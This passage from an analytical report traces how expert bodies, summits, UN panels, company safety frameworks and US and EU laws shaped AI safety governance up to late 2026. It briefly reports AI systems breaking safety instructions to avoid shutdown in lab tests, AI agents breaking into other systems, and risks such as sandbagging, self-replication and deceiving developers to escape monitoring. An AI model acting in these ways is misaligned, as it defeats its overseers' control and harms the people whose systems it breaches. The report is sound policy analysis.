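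A small network of AI researchers fits Haas's definition better than AI researchers as a whole, who disagree about how likely a loss of control is and whether it deserves more attention than present harms. The same people appear at every step. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio takes part in the main dialogue between Chinese and Western scientists, helped write the Singapore Consensus, chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN's scientific panel and signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Haas would expect such overlap in an effective community, but it makes agreement among these documents weaker evidence than agreement among five separate groups would be.

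### The scientists' dialogues and the Singapore Consensus

The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together senior Chinese and Western scientists since October 2023. At their second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, they proposed a list of things that no AI system should do. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* mentions self-replication, power-seeking, autonomous cyberattacks and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). The supporters included Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, and Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

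The Beijing statement ruled out systems that copy or improve themselves without "explicit human approval". Ten weeks later, the Seoul ministers used the same three words when they named self-replication among the severe risks. This is some of the best textual evidence that the dialogues influenced the ministers' text, but the drafters could have drawn on other sources. Researchers who test models had been studying "autonomous replication and adaptation" since 2023, and the ministers used that phrase too.

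The ministers also weakened the scientists' proposed prohibition to a description of a risk. Prominent Chinese scientists had supported the prohibition, but the Chinese government did not join the ministers' statement.

The dialogue's third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, produced a proposal closer to the 2026 call. The scientists asked for an international body to bring national safety authorities together and ensure that states adopted basic precautions, including model registration and "tripwires" (warning levels that trigger action). Two years later, 22 leaders asked UN members to explore an institution that could convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

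The Singapore Consensus, published in May 2025, divides technical research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release. More than 100 people from 11 countries contributed to it, after a conference hosted by Singapore's government. They looked for subjects on which rival companies and countries could cooperate without giving away an advantage, as competing aircraft makers do when they share safety information.

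A research agenda is easier to accept than a prohibition because it doesn't require any government or company to stop doing anything. It can still influence later negotiations, since diplomats can't agree on a common test until researchers have developed one. Singapore joined the September call and proposed that the UN consider a framework convention. Its government may have learned from the scientists it hosted, or may have hosted them because it already held these views.

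### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which summarises research on the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI. An interim version came out just before the Seoul summit in May 2024, and the first full edition followed in January 2025. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). An advisory panel included nominees from 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, but the experts had full control over the content.

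Better evidence has not led directly to stronger summit declarations. The Seoul ministers were specific about severe risks soon after the interim version of the International AI Safety Report. The Paris statement, issued less than two weeks after the first full edition, and the New Delhi Declaration, published the same month as the second, said far less about them. The hosts' priorities and American objections apparently mattered more than the evidence.

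The report has had a clearer effect on other experts. Its 2025 edition described an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers may act too late if they wait for firm evidence, or choose the wrong measures if they act early. The UN panel adopted the term in July 2026 and cited the second edition. The agreement that observers see between the two reports is partly a result of the UN panel drawing on the earlier one.

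### The UN scientific panel

An expert advisory body appointed by UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended creating a UN scientific panel. Minkara, writing for the UN's Washington information centre, calls the panel the direct product of that recommendation. After UN member states agreed on the terms in August 2025, Guterres proposed 40 people from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that they were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates.

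The General Assembly appointed the AI panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States, which had requested the recorded vote, voted against, as did Paraguay. The American delegate called the panel and the Global Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member's links with state institutions. China wanted the panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue.

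The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July, with data that ran to about May. Its main findings on safety were:

- AI abilities are improving faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. In one study, the length of software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months.
- Nobody can guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. In laboratory tests, some systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down.
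- Leading developers have begun to hold back models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but they define the thresholds themselves and no outsider verifies them.
- Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.
- More than 40 types of governance instrument exist, but hardly anyone measures whether they work.

The panel chose to make no policy recommendations. At the launch, a journalist asked why it had not proposed an international body to examine models before release. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence, according to a United Nations transcript. His co-chair, the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa, said this restraint made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

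Evidence and advice are not always easy to separate in practice. The panel described a UN-based platform for dialogue with developers as a "promising option" and wrote that more sustained discussions were needed. It also compared AI with medicines and aircraft, which independent bodies assess, and concluded that assurance about AI safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". A government could easily read this comparison as an argument for outside checks.

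Twelve weeks later, the September leaders asked for outside evaluation, verification and access to trusted expertise in every region, all of which address gaps that the panel had identified. The request for regional expertise most strongly suggests the panel's influence, because the summer's break-ins gave governments no particular reason to make it. But developing countries had been asking for such help for years, so the idea could also have come from them.

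### The dispute over the panel's independence

Governments argued about the independence of the UN's AI panel before it existed. Developing countries wanted governments to have a larger role in nominating experts and some way to guide the panel, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Governments disagreed less about the panel's independence from large technology companies.

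After the report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026) that the panel had not shown how it protected itself from either influence. The panel named its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts or conditions, and it published no declarations of its members' interests. It relied on evidence from developers while warning that developers assess themselves. Tucker and colleagues also questioned why the panel gave more attention to frontier AI and catastrophic risk than to the harms of existing systems, a choice that matched the research interests of some prominent members.

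They said that none of this proves capture, and Dignum, who had served on the advisory body that recommended the panel, was not hostile to the idea. Their most serious complaint about a scientific body is that its report doesn't show where members disagreed. The panel's mandate is to document both consensus and disagreement, but the report presents a "broad consensus" and notes only that no member has to endorse every point. Ressa called the findings the minimum that all 40 members could accept. Readers therefore can't tell which findings were contested, or how many members wanted a stronger or weaker version.

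Both co-chairs had also signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines before their appointment. A government that opposes red lines could cite those signatures to dismiss the panel's evidence, even though experts are entitled to political views and the panel did not endorse the call. This risk makes published rules on conflicts of interest more useful.

At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, which exposes the wording to political pressure but also makes it harder for them to disown the result. The UN's AI panel gives governments no such veto, so they have little stake in its findings. *The Science of AI Is Too Important to Be Left to the Scientists* argues more broadly that scientific independence often leads to political irrelevance. The AI panel's members wrote its first report in about six weeks, while an IPCC assessment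 takes six or seven years and includes extensive outside review.

### Testing two sets of demands

Two expert appeals can be compared with what governments took up. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "clear and verifiable red lines", with shared thresholds and strong enforcement. It now has more than 300 prominent signatories, including senior staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Its organisers gave examples of what could be banned, such as AI control of nuclear launches, mass surveillance and self-replication without human authorisation, but left the final list to scientists and diplomats.

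The Rome Declaration, officially the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), came out of a Vatican meeting in July 2026. Clarke's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (2026) reports that more than 200 people took part, including Nobel laureates, nuclear weapons experts, religious leaders and staff from three leading AI companies. They wanted governments and companies to make a coordinated slowdown possible. They also wanted a treaty against "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command systems, and no fully automated self-improvement of AI unless people can monitor and stop it.

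The table compares these demands with three later initiatives: the September call, the Paris Call and Britain's plan for a Manchester Compact.

| Demand | Who made it | What governments did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared thresholds | Red lines call | The September call would have states meet when models cross thresholds, but sets none |
| International verification | Both | The September call asks UN members to explore an institution that could enable it |
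| Outside evaluation | Rome Declaration | All three initiatives include it in some form |
| Ability to shut systems down | Rome Declaration, and the red lines call as an example | Developers promise it in the Paris Call |
| Legal responsibility of developers | Rome Declaration | Governments promise clearer liability rules in the Paris Call |
| Bans on specific uses or abilities | Red lines call | Dropped |
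| Limits on automated self-improvement | Rome Declaration, and the red lines call as an example | Dropped |
| Coordinated slowdown | Rome Declaration | Dropped |
| Treaty on AI in nuclear command | Rome Declaration | Absent |
| Binding agreement with enforcement | Red lines call | Absent |
| Incident reporting | Neither | In the September call and the British plan |

Governments mostly took up procedures, such as who should examine a model and when states should meet, and left out prohibitions on what developers may build. Procedures are easier to agree on because a government can support testing without deciding in advance what result should stop a release. They also make a later prohibition easier to enforce, so an advocate of red lines could see them as a first stage. Without any prohibition, though, a verifier would have no definite rule to check developers against.

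Some of the matches are weak evidence that these two appeals had any effect. The Seoul ministers had already discussed thresholds in 2024, and outside evaluation was a familiar idea by 2026. The match on nuclear weapons also needs care, because the American and Chinese presidents had agreed in 2024 that humans should control them. The Rome participants added the demand for a treaty.

### The end-2026 deadline

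The organisers of the red lines call had suggested a route to an agreement. The UN panel would publish a brief on red lines, governments would endorse a first set in New Delhi, and the Global Dialogue in Geneva would summarise a worldwide consultation on them. By the end of 2026, the General Assembly would adopt a resolution inviting negotiations, or a group of willing states would start talks on a treaty.

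Governments did not follow this route. The New Delhi Declaration contains no red lines, and some participants in the July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought the Geneva debate had stayed abstract. The July report lists planned panel briefs on subjects such as the environment, child safety and how well governance instruments work, but none on red lines. The September call comes closest to the proposed coalition of willing states. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) described the call's demands as binding safety measures, but the leaders did not open treaty negotiations.

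As of 5 December 2026, governments had not agreed on red lines and had scheduled no negotiation that could produce an agreement by the end of the year. According to Enikos.gr, Norway's prime minister had said he would be encouraged if the G7 and Britain's G20 presidency took up the September proposals. This timetable points to 2027 at the earliest.

The deadline was probably never realistic for an operational agreement with enforcement, given American opposition. It may still have helped the campaigners, who report contact with diplomats from more than twenty countries and six workshops in six months. Nicolas Moës heads The Future Society, one of the groups behind the September call for red lines. He said afterwards that keeping control of frontier models would take diplomatic, political and financial capital as well as statements, according to Finance.ua's *20 країн вимагають створити глобальний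 регулятор штучного інтелекту*.

### Research, incidents or company warnings

The rival explanation is that governments acted because of what happened in the summer of 2026. The best evidence for it is timing. Neither the red lines call in September 2025 nor the Safety Report in February 2026 led to a statement like the governments' September 2026 call, which came only after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed break-ins by their own models. The request for incident reporting also supports this explanation, because neither expert appeal included it and a government that has just learned of several incidents has an obvious reason to ask for it.

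Companies may also have had an influence. By June, OpenAI had joined Anthropic in asking for an international watchdog, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. In late July, more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders asked the American government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. The Norwegian prime minister, explaining his initiative, cited company heads who said they were losing control of their products. But if those warnings had determined its content, the initiative would probably have included a call for a slowdown, which the same company heads wanted.

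The September text cannot settle which explanation is right, because the leaders cited both recent incidents and warnings from scientists and executives, as The Straits Times reported. The scientists were also responding to events. The press release for the Global Call for AI Red Lines mentioned growing concern about AI incidents, including cases of delusion and suicide. The two explanations are compatible in Haas's theory, in which shocks lead uncertain officials to consult experts.

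Most plausibly, incidents and company warnings determined when governments acted, while experts supplied much of what governments asked for. A break-in by an AI agent is a reason to call for better computer security and prompt reporting, but not by itself for capability thresholds or an institution that convenes states when a model crosses one. Scientists had proposed something very similar to these last two measures in Venice. The organisers of the September call also had only a few days to write it, so they had good reason to reuse existing ideas.

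The participant list from the campaigners' workshops offers a rough check. It includes officials from Britain, Brazil, Canada, Denmark, the EU, India, Japan and Singapore. Four of these eight later joined the September call (Canada, Denmark, the European Commission and Singapore). That is a much higher share than among all the world's states, but governments that attend such workshops are probably already interested. Norway and Finland, which started the initiative, are not on the list.

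Drafting records could better distinguish between the explanations, especially dated drafts and briefing notes from the Norwegian and Finnish governments. If officials were already working on thresholds and verification before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July, incidents can't explain those clauses. If the ideas first appeared in September, comments from other governments, meeting records and interviews with the drafters could show who suggested them. An early draft containing a call for a slowdown would also show who removed that call.

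To credit researchers with a clause, one would need to find it in their advice and in the final text, but not in the draft they commented on. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) commented on the first draft of the UN panel's terms. It recommended timing the panel's annual report to coincide with the Global Dialogue, and the panel now does this. But the draft already asked the panel to present its findings to the Dialogue, so the researchers can't take much credit for the result. They also proposed an advisory council that could review the report and add footnotes, but the final panel has no such council.

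## How company safety practices become government requirements

Scientists proposed limits on dangerous AI, but companies were the first to put any into practice. In 2023 a few developers began to write capability thresholds into their safety policies, promising to add safeguards or stop if a model reached one. The practice then spread to an international pledge, an official EU code and, by the end of 2026, the laws of California and New York. Lawmakers made it more binding as it spread, but they left the promise to stop out of the two state laws.

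### From company policy to the Seoul pledge

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. It sorted models into safety levels, a system borrowed from laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and required stricter safeguards at each higher level. If its models advanced faster than its safeguards, the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models". The nonprofit now called METR had helped develop this type of policy and urged other developers to adopt it. In December 2023, OpenAI followed with a framework that graded models from low to critical risk and allowed the release only of those that scored medium or lower with safeguards in place.

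These policies score high on precision but low on obligation and delegation. Their rules were fairly exact, but the companies could rewrite them at will and judged their own compliance.

The British government brought the idea into diplomacy. Shortly before the Bletchley summit, it asked leading developers to publish their safety policies and included "responsible capability scaling", its name for the practice, in a guide to good safety processes. Six months later, Britain and South Korea based the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the same practice. In Seoul, sixteen companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable". They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

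According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine texts on frontier AI by the Washington think tank CSIS, the Seoul wording probably reflects weeks of negotiation with the companies. The Seoul text is one of the two lightest in the comparison. Companies with very different policies had to accept the same wording, and each could still choose its own thresholds, so the text became less precise and scored {–,p,–}. The two governments gained no power to check anything, but they did get a list of names and a deadline, which critics later used against the companies that missed it.

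In April 2026 Anthropic acted as the pledge requires by withholding its Mythos model from the public because the model was so good at finding security flaws. It gave access only to vetted organisations. CSIS points out that no authority could have forced Anthropic to do this, and that another company might have released the model.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Legislators left the details to a code of practice because the technology was so new.

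The code's safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, filled in those details mostly with existing company practices. Signatories commit to "a state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework" with risk tiers "defined in terms of model capabilities". They may keep developing or selling a model only if its risks "are determined to be acceptable". Each company still sets its own tiers and decides whether its models' risks are acceptable, but it has to show its framework to the European AI Office, part of the European Commission.

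Yoshua Bengio chaired the code's working group on technical risk mitigation. He had campaigned for a California bill on frontier AI, and began work on the code shortly after the state's governor vetoed the bill. Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI all commented on the European and American drafts.

Companies choose whether to sign the code, but the duties behind it are compulsory. A signatory can use the code to show that it complies with the Act, while a company that refuses to sign must show this another way. The duties have applied since August 2025. The Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission's power to impose them was scheduled to begin in August 2026. The code therefore scores {o,P,d} and is the first step in this history backed by any legal obligation.

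The drafters argued hardest about who should test the models. The final version requires signatories to use outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or they can't find qualified experts. Industry representatives said that even this went beyond the Act, and Bengio replied that companies should not "grade their own homework".

### California's SB 53

SB 1047, the bill Bengio had supported, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and placed duties on the operators of large computing clusters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), they recommended an approach they called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that under this approach companies design their own risk management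 and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, used that advice to rewrite a smaller bill, SB 53. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced the changes on 9 July 2025, the day before the EU code came out. Anthropic published its own proposal for a transparency law the same week. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September.

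California's SB 53, as recorded in the AGORA database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The requirements apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model.

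The law's key requirement is that a company "comply with" its own framework. Any safeguard the company writes into that framework therefore becomes a legal duty, even though the state has no say over what the framework contains. This makes the law high in obligation but only moderate in precision.

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). That is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company large enough to face these duties. Lawmakers reduced the maximum from a planned $10 million, one of many late changes to the bill listed in an analysis prepared for the California Legislature. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and kept companies' risk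 assessments of their internal models confidential. In July 2025 they added a requirement to hire outside evaluators, but they later removed it, and the final text only requires companies to disclose the extent to which they used any.

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the "verify" half of the approach is missing because the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Newsom conceded that the law "does a little, not enough". The law scores a moderate d on delegation because a court can penalise a breach but nobody regularly checks for one.

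California began to address this in September 2026, when Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. The laws create a framework for independent audits of AI systems and a state register of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, before California had finished its own. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments and signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendments replaced much of the original text with language from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

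The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* clearly borrows from California's law. Both are justified, in almost identical sentences, on the grounds that major developers have already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice" but not all of them publish enough. The requirements differ by a few words. California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" thresholds, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them.

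The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so New York could not yet penalise anyone under it in early December 2026. The maximum penalty will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include a company failing to comply with its own framework.

New York also created more institutions to carry out its law than California did. A new office in the state's financial regulator will implement the Act and can write further rules. Large developers must register with the office and pay for its work. The attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced systems and help the office review companies' frameworks.

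Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, resembles the other two laws but requires independent audits.

### What the promise gained and lost

| Text | Duty to stop | Score | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, September 2023 | Pause training if safeguards fall behind | {–,P,–} | None |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Don't develop or deploy if risks stay above the threshold | {–,p,–} | None |
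| EU code, July 2025 | Proceed only if risks are acceptable | {o,P,d} | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, for breaching the Act |
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Only if the company's own framework contains one | {O,p,d} | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Only if the company's own framework contains one | {O,p,D} | $1 million, then $3 million |

Abbott and his colleagues designed these scales for commitments between states, which rarely have a court to enforce them. Almost any statute scores high on obligation, so the scores make the American laws look slightly stronger than they are. The column on stopping shows more clearly what changed. An earlier version of the RAISE Act would have forbidden developers to release high-risk models in New York, but lawmakers removed the provision. No text in the table contains a capability threshold that a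 government has set.

Companies have been loosening their frameworks at the same time. OpenAI's April 2025 revision, for instance, allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. SB 53 does not prevent this, but it requires a company that makes a material change to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. xAI, which deleted its specific thresholds in 2025, might now find it harder to omit thresholds altogether, but it could set one so high that no model would reach it.

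The law may even encourage weaker promises. Before 2026 a company could adopt a strict policy and ignore it without legal penalty, but now the attorney general can sue if it breaks any exact promise. Several leading developers weakened their pledges to pause in the months around the law's start. Competition explains that at least as well as fear of a $1 million fine, so it isn't evidence that the law backfired. But holding companies to their own promises without setting a minimum standard does give them a reason to be vague. The duty to justify each change in public counters this, because companies that make excuses for departing from a norm show that it exists.

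The federal government has also withdrawn a safety reporting requirement. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to require developers of large models to tell the government about their safety measures (FedScoop, *Apple agrees to White House AI commitments*). A later president can revoke an executive order, and President Trump revoked this one when he returned to office in January 2025.

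### How much the laws cover

The American laws cover fewer models and fewer dangers than the European one. The EU applies its strictest duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and can also designate smaller models. CSIS cites estimates from May 2026 that only three models, from xAI and OpenAI, exceeded the American threshold, while about fifteen more exceeded the European one. The estimates probably miss some models, since New York officials expect Anthropic to register too.

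The EU code also covers large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, which the American laws leave out. New York gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and California gives them 15 days, but both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The EU code sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. California's definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, some events that cause death or injury, and cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. If an agent broke into a health database but did little damage, as an OpenAI agent did in Australia in June 2026, the incident would probably not qualify unless the agent had also deceived the company. Even if the incident qualified, the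 report would go to California's emergency services office, not to Australia. Singer and colleagues regard SB 53 as a first step and want the state to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

### Pledges, copied wording and legal references

A government can make a voluntary safety practice firmer by bringing companies together to commit to it publicly. The Biden White House did this in 2023, and Britain and South Korea did it later in Seoul. This method is quick, requires no legislation and can include companies from several countries. It produces a dated text that names the companies, but enforcement depends on journalists and campaigners, at least until a legislature takes up the issue.

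Lawmakers can also copy a text that others have already negotiated. New York's use of Californian wording is the clearest case. CSIS suspects a lock-in effect. In its account, once California had settled on a version that companies could tolerate, legislators in New York and Massachusetts moved towards it, and companies had good reason to prefer one set of rules to three. Lawmakers also copied the figure of 10²⁶ operations. Biden's executive order introduced it, SB 1047 reused it, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act kept it after Trump had revoked the order. Copying spreads a rule quickly, but it is little evidence of whether the second legislature was convinced by the reasons for it.

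Third, a statute can refer to a practice and attach consequences to it. California's SB 53 treats voluntary frameworks as the industry's standard and makes them compulsory. It also requires companies to describe how they incorporate "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". Because companies must comply with their own frameworks, an international standard with no legal force could become enforceable in California once a company writes it into its framework. Another clause lets the state accept federal guidance on incident reporting in place of its own rules. A company that chooses to follow the guidance and fails to do so breaks California law, even if the guidance isn't binding under federal law.

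These routes overlap because the same people use them. CSIS says the texts developed side by side between late 2023 and 2025, and rejects the idea that Europe simply exported its rules. The Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani was vice-chair of one of the EU code's working groups and a co-author of the California report. Some people who worked on *Trust but Verify* have since moved to Anthropic, to OpenAI and to the Californian office that receives incident reports. With so few people involved, it is hard to tell which text influenced which, and agreement between Brussels, Sacramento and Albany is weaker evidence of a wide consensus than it would be if the three had worked independently. CSIS notes that people from the Global South were conspicuously absent.

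### Pressure without a licensing law

The federal government has changed how companies act without a statute on testing frontier models. After Anthropic restricted Mythos in April 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was considering an order under which such models would be released only "after they've been proven safe", which would have been a licensing system.

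The order that Trump signed on 2 June was much milder, since it called for a voluntary framework for early access and ruled out compulsory licences. But it also called for classified tests of models' hacking abilities to identify which models the framework covers, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. If officials have completed those tests, they have secretly set the kind of capability threshold that California and New York left to companies.

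Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used a stronger instrument, an export control directive that blocked people who were not American citizens from using Mythos or Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic had to withdraw both models until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). OpenAI then limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Export controls rest on a statute, but Congress wrote it to restrict what foreigners can obtain, and it contains no safety standard for developers to meet.

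The framework is only weakly binding on paper, but three weeks without its best products would cost a company more than any fine under SB 53. A developer that has seen a rival cut off from its foreign customers overnight will probably treat early access as a requirement.

A practice enforced through unpublished rules is a poor foundation for a norm, because companies can't tell what conduct would satisfy officials and other governments can't copy a rule they haven't seen. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (9 September 2026), a group of advocates asked Trump to publish the framework. The administration was still refusing to release information about it in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). Secrecy may be sensible for tests of hacking ability, since a developer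 could train a model to pass a published test. It is harder to justify for the rules on who must submit a model and what happens afterwards.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The document's formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, and its text fills a single page. Each company promised four layers of control:

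1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives everyone's reports.

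The first layer is a response to break-ins that summer by models from three of the signatories. The requirement for an outside auditor is more surprising, because California's lawmakers had dropped a similar requirement a year earlier, and the companies now accepted it from an administration that opposes state AI laws.

However, the Accord's promise is looser than it looks. Each company chooses its own auditor, and Business Standard points out that the text specifies no common testing method. The auditor checks whether controls are "operating as intended", which means as the company intended. The four layers include no capability threshold and no duty to stop, so a company could pass its audit with a model that would have triggered a pause under Anthropic's 2023 policy. A fair score is {–,–,d}.

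The Accord also contains no penalty. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), thought the White House had moved towards lighter regulation, the opposite direction from its June order. The two policies can coexist, though, because the Accord governs how companies run themselves and the early-access framework still lets officials see the models.

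One clause of the accord says that, as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). The signatories add that they will carry out the steps whether or not anyone requires them to. An executive who signed this would find it awkward to tell Congress that a compulsory audit is unworkable. But the clause doesn't commit anyone to a bill or a date. Companies also intended their 2023 promises to the White House to last until regulation replaced them, and three years later Congress had still not passed a general law on frontier AI.

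The administration made the Accord more exact on 3 December, when its AI task force met the companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates:

- By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

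In January, outsiders will be able to see whether six companies have named an auditor. This improves on the 2023 promises, which had no such dates. But the White House announced no duty to publish what the auditors find, so outsiders may not be able to judge the quality of the audits.

California could make part of the Accord enforceable before Congress does. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how their internal governance works. If a signatory describes its new auditor and board committee in its California framework, it must follow that description or publish a change. The state could sue a signatory that did neither, even though the president had called the promise a moral one.

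### Whether law led and diplomacy followed

Frontier developers' legal duties to assess catastrophic risks come from domestic and EU law, and no international declaration imposes such a duty. The only general treaty on AI is not yet in force and lets its parties decide how to deal with private firms. In February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, governments meeting in New Delhi still endorsed voluntary, industry-led measures, along with "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation", as quoted by MeriTalk. Leaders did call for mandatory testing that September, but more than a year after the EU's duties had begun.

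Diplomats took up thresholds, which were already a company practice, in Seoul in May 2024, well before any legislature required companies to define them. The Seoul pledge probably helped the later laws that made the practice binding, because several companies published their first frameworks just before the pledge's deadline. Without those frameworks, Californian lawmakers would have found it harder to write, seven months after that deadline, that the major developers had already established frameworks as an industry best practice.

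It is harder to show that the latest diplomatic texts follow the laws. The September call, which the president of the European Commission signed, includes independent evaluators, shared incident reports and thresholds, all of which were already in the EU code. But most other signatories have no comparable law, and the summer's break-ins gave them separate reasons to support these measures. The call is also stricter than SB 53 on outside testing. If diplomats were simply copying legislation, their texts would probably include details such as a 72-hour deadline or a definition of a serious incident, but no such details have appeared so far.

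The United States could also reverse its shift from voluntary practices to binding rules. In December 2025 Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A bipartisan draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, would adopt the main elements of the state laws nationally and block states from regulating AI development for three years. If the final version kept a duty to comply with published frameworks, it would extend California's rule to the whole country, where most leading developers are based. If it kept only the block on state laws, the EU's rules would be the only binding ones among those described here, and American diplomats would have no domestic standard to offer other countries.

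## Human control of weapons and the talks between Washington and Beijing

No treaty in force governs how companies test frontier models, but armed forces have long had binding rules on the use of any weapon, including weapons with AI. Diplomats have also spent more than ten years discussing weapons that choose their own targets, far longer than they have discussed frontier models. Nearly all governments in those talks accept that people must keep some control over such weapons, but they disagree about what control requires and whether the law should specify this.

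### What the law requires of any weapon

International humanitarian law regulates the conduct of war. Its rule of distinction requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians and civilian property, and to attack only the military targets. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule of precautions requires commanders to take feasible steps to spare civilians, such as checking a target and calling off a strike when the facts change. The UN General Assembly reaffirmed in 2025 that an army may not use a weapon if it can't do so within the law.

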